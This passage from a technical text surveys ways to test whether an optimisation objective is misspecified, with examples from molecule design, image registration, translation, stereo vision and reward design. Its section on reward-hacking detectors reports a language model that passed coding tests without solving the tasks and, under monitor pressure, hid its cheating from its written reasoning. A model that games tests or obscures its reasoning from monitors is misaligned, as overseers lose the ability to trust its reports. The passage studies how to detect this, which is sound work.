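If the optimisation score rises but the model control score does not, the search is exploiting chance features of one training run. If both rise but the data control score does not, the search is exploiting peculiarities of the first half of the data. Renz and colleagues found that the optimisation score increasingly exceeded the control scores as the search went on.

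Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) questioned this reading in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They showed that the classifiers disagreed about molecules in the original data, before any search. Suppose real molecules that score 0.9 on the optimisation model average 0.6 on the data control. If the molecules from a search also score 0.9 and 0.6, the search has added no new error, despite the gap of 0.3. If they scored 0.3 on the control instead, that would be evidence of exploitation. The test therefore needs a baseline from ordinary solutions with similar optimisation scores.

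Control models also miss any error that both halves of the data share. If every known active molecule contains the same ring of atoms, all three classifiers may score molecules with that ring highly, whether or not the ring causes the activity. Only an experiment on new molecules can show whether it does.

In one case from medical imaging, several apparently separate measures failed together. Image registration aligns two scans, such as those of two people's brains, by finding which point in one corresponds to each point in the other. The true correspondence is usually unknown, so researchers have often judged an alignment by how similar the aligned scans look, or by how well tissues such as grey and white matter overlap.

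*Image similarity and tissue overlaps as surrogates for image registration accuracy* (Rohlfing, 2012) tests these measures with a deliberately useless program. The program ranks the points of each scan by brightness and pairs points of equal rank, regardless of position. For example, suppose two scans are already correctly aligned, and the same four points have brightness 10, 40, 20 and 30 in one scan and 12, 29, 22 and 41 in the other.

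| Alignment | Differences in brightness | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (no movement) | 2, 11, 2, 11 | 6.5 |
| By brightness rank (swaps the second and fourth points) | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1.5 |

The wrong alignment looks more than four times as good. It also does well on tissue overlap, because tissues differ in brightness, so pairing points by brightness mostly pairs them by tissue too. Rohlfing's program did extremely well on both measures. Of the measures he tested, only the overlap of small, localised anatomical regions reliably separated reasonable alignments from absurd ones, because those regions depend on position as well as brightness.

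Adding more measures does not help if they all use the same information, as the loss and the position error did in the motion-capture experiments. A useful check is to build a deliberately bad solution, as Rohlfing did. If it scores well on the proposed held-out measure, that measure cannot detect the fault.

A held-out measure becomes less reliable if designers use it to choose between solutions. They then need a second measure that nobody looks at until the end, just as people who train networks need test data as well as validation data.

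### Raising the optimisation strength in steps

A single held-out score shows how good one solution is but not whether further optimisation would improve it. The third test is to run the same search at several strengths and plot the cost and the held-out measure for each. Doubling the number of steps or samples each time is sensible, because the effect of best-of-n sampling grows roughly with the logarithm of n. If the cost keeps falling while the held-out measure gets worse, as in the reward-model experiments, the search has passed the point where optimising the objective further is useful.

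Translation is convenient for this test because the beam size directly sets the strength of the search. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey by Stahlberg, reports such a test on an English–German system. Translation quality was highest at a beam size of 10, as measured by BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a human translation. With larger beams, the translations became shorter than the human ones and BLEU fell. Stahlberg and Byrne link this decline to a drop in search errors. The objective would have seemed sound to a developer who tried only beam sizes up to 10.

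The warning sign of a misspecified objective is a fall in the held-out measure larger than the variation between repeated runs. A widening gap between the selected optimiser's score and the held-out measure is not itself a warning sign, because selection inflates that score.

The same runs can also show how well the cost ranks solutions. The correlation between the cost and the intended objective should cover only the best solutions, since a strong search chooses among those. A proxy can separate terrible chip layouts from decent ones but be no help in ranking the decent ones, and a high correlation over all layouts would hide this.

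But a correlation among the best solutions is hard to interpret. In the earlier model, the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, both normal with variance 1. The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.71 over all candidates and only about 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy, even though the proxy is no less accurate there. The correlation falls because the top candidates have nearly equal proxy values, so the differences in their true values come mostly from the errors.

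The slope is more stable than the correlation. In this model, an extra unit of proxy value brings half a unit of true value on average, both among the top 1% and over all candidates. A slope near zero among the best solutions means that more optimisation is wasted, and a negative slope means that it does harm. Both estimates need a fair number of solutions. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.30 from zero takes about 45 solutions, more than either chip-placement study had for each of its correlations.

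*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) applies a similar idea to translation. It uses an exact method to find a larger group of top-scoring translations and measures the model's errors over that group, because the single best translation may be unrepresentative. The main weakness of this third test is that behaviour may change just beyond the strongest search anyone has tried, and an exact method removes that weakness. For example, the traffic policies that stopped on the ramp appeared only when the networks became large enough. Most problems have no exact search, so the test can show only that the objective has not failed under the searches tried so far.

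### Comparing unlike optimisers

Two optimisers with different search rules may reach different solutions with about the same cost. If those solutions differ in ways that matter, the cost function doesn't capture something important. Someone then has to inspect or score the solutions to find out what is missing.

Xiaofei Huang's *Cooperative Optimization for Energy Minimization* compares two very different methods, graph cuts and cooperative optimisation, on the same stereo energy, the older kind that ignores hidden pixels. Cooperative optimisation divides the energy into one part for each pixel, minimises the parts separately and adjusts each part towards its neighbours' solutions in the next round. It ran about 20 times as fast as graph cuts but always ended at a slightly higher energy.

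| Image pair | Extra energy of cooperative optimisation | Wrong visible pixels, cooperative | Wrong visible pixels, graph cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 2.3% | 0.18% | 0.36% |
| Sawtooth | 0.9% | 1.35% | 1.38% |
| Tsukuba | 2.7% | 2.59% | 2.04% |
| Venus | 0.6% | 1.65% | 1.93% |

On three of the four pairs, the solution with the higher energy had fewer wrong pixels. For this energy, then, a difference of up to two or three per cent is almost useless for predicting accuracy, and a designer can stop optimising once the remaining gains are smaller than that.

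The places where the solutions differ may point to the faulty term. On Map, the two methods differ most near the edges of objects, where graph cuts get 4.52% of pixels wrong and cooperative optimisation gets 2.46% wrong. On Tsukuba, graph cuts do better overall because they get only 1.05% of pixels wrong on surfaces without texture, compared with 2.61% for cooperative optimisation. They do slightly worse on textured surfaces. Both patterns point to the smoothness penalty as the term to examine, since it fills in plain surfaces but also discourages the sudden changes of depth at edges. The other image pairs do not all fit this explanation, and four pairs are too few to confirm it.

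Visible differences can also come from the optimiser. In a benchmark that stitches photographs into a panorama, Szeliski and colleagues found that several weaker optimisers left slices of people floating in the air. Two stronger ones did not, so a better optimiser was the right remedy in that case. It is therefore important to compare the costs before blaming the objective.

When different optimisers find similar solutions, search error becomes less likely, but the objective may still be wrong. In *Graph cuts always find a global optimum for Potts models*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2021) compared graph cuts with an exact solver on a stereo image. Graph cuts took less than ten seconds and the exact solver more than four hours, but the two solutions gave the same label to over 99% of the pixels. We would expect similar results if the objective were wrong but both methods minimised it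 well.

Lang and colleagues also prove a result that suggests a further check. For energies that charge a fixed penalty whenever two neighbouring pixels have different labels, any solution at which this form of graph cuts stops is the exact minimum of a slightly different problem, with the same mismatch costs but some smoothness weights up to twice as large. On several vision problems, they certified that all the minima obtainable by such changes were close to the minimum of the original problem.

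When the weights in a cost function are partly guesswork, a designer can double one of them and solve the problem again. If the solution hardly changes, the exact weight does not matter much. If the solution is completely different, it depends on a number that nobody had good reason to choose. This check cannot detect a missing term, because changing the existing weights will not add one.

### Flagging unusual behaviour

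The fifth test looks for behaviour that differs from behaviour the designers expected or already trust. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's study of misspecified rewards includes a benchmark for this, called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and must classify the unknown policy as acceptable or not. The benchmark uses the true reward to determine the correct answers, but the detector has no access to that reward.

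The study's simple detectors compare the probabilities that two policies give to each action and treat a large difference as suspicious. The study scores them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad policy is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so none was reliable across the benchmark.

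A good new strategy also differs from the trusted policy, so a detector that flags every difference will reject improvements. A harmful policy may differ only slightly in its actions, so comparing actions may miss it. Comparing the situations that the policies reach, as in the χ² penalty, would help with the second problem but not with the first.

Another approach is to treat the written objective itself as uncertain. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that a designer chose the proxy reward because it produced good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. If w stands for a possible true reward and p for the proxy, they take

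probability of choosing p, given w = exp(β × true reward, under w, of the behaviour that p produces) / (the same expression summed over all possible proxies)

where β measures how carefully the designer chose. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible w, given the proxy.

Suppose a designer writes a proxy reward for a robot that crosses a landscape of paths and grass, without considering lava. The robot behaves the same in that landscape whatever lava is worth, so the designer's choice of proxy reward carries no information about lava. Suppose also that a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and that each square of path is worth −1. In a new landscape, one route to the target crosses five squares of path, and a shortcut crosses two squares of path and one of lava.

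| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Short cut | −12 | −2 | 8 | −2 | −12 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short cut, so representing the uncertainty is not enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for bad cases, and it keeps to the path. The wide spread of values for the short cut is also a sign to the designer that the proxy is unreliable there.

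This method finds gaps between the proxy and the intended objective that appear in new situations. It is less useful when the designer misjudged a familiar situation, because it assumes the proxy worked well there. The robot also needs some feature that distinguishes lava from path, and planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid harmless new things too.

### Recent detectors of reward hacking

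For language models, the detector is now often another language model that reads a record of the run. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that had learned during training to pass coding tests without solving the tasks. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught about 60% of the runs with two recurring exploits, while one that also read the model's written reasoning caught about 95%.

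The higher figure depends on the model writing down what it is doing. When the researchers included the monitor's verdict in the training reward and optimised strongly, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor was no longer useful as a held-out measure because it had become part of the proxy.

Detection rates are lower when the exploits are more varied. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents 517 coding runs that cover 54 kinds of exploit. The best detector, GPT-5.2, caught 45% of the exploits when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it could compare several runs.

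False alarms matter too, especially when exploits are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain an exploit, and a monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the other runs. It flags 95 runs with exploits and 495 without, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct. That may be accurate enough for choosing which runs people should read, but not for correcting the scores automatically.

### When there is no good solution and no second measure

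When nobody has a trusted solution and the cost is the only measure, a designer can build a test problem from a known answer. For motion reconstruction, the designer can simulate a person's movement, render a video of it, and compare the movement the optimiser recovers with the true joint positions. Mathematicians can test a search on a problem with a proven limit, like the one that exposed AlphaEvolve's impossible scores, before they trust it on an open problem. Constructed problems can't reveal errors caused by things the designer left out, such as loose clothing in the simulated video.

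A lower bound on the objective can rule out search error even when the correct solution is unknown. For the older stereo energy, the best solutions on four image pairs were within 0.1% of the bound that TRW calculates. If such a solution looks wrong, the objective must be misspecified, because no optimiser could lower the energy noticeably. For the energy that allows for hidden pixels, Kolmogorov and Rother found gaps of 1.3% to 3.3%, which leaves some room for search error. Someone still has to recognise that a solution is wrong, because the bound cannot show this.

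People can often tell which of two solutions is better even when they could not write down the goal or produce a good solution themselves. A modest number of such comparisons gives a rough held-out measure of the intended objective. This method fails when a fault takes expert knowledge or a long time to notice, such as a timing error in a chip layout that looks neat.

If people cannot judge the solutions either, the only remaining methods are comparing unlike optimisers and looking for unusual behaviour. The first can show that the cost leaves a choice open and the second that a policy has changed, but neither can show which option is better. A designer can still limit how far the optimiser searches and test the results where mistakes are reversible. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues does not solve this problem, because it needs a bound on the angle, which has to come from some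 knowledge of the goal.
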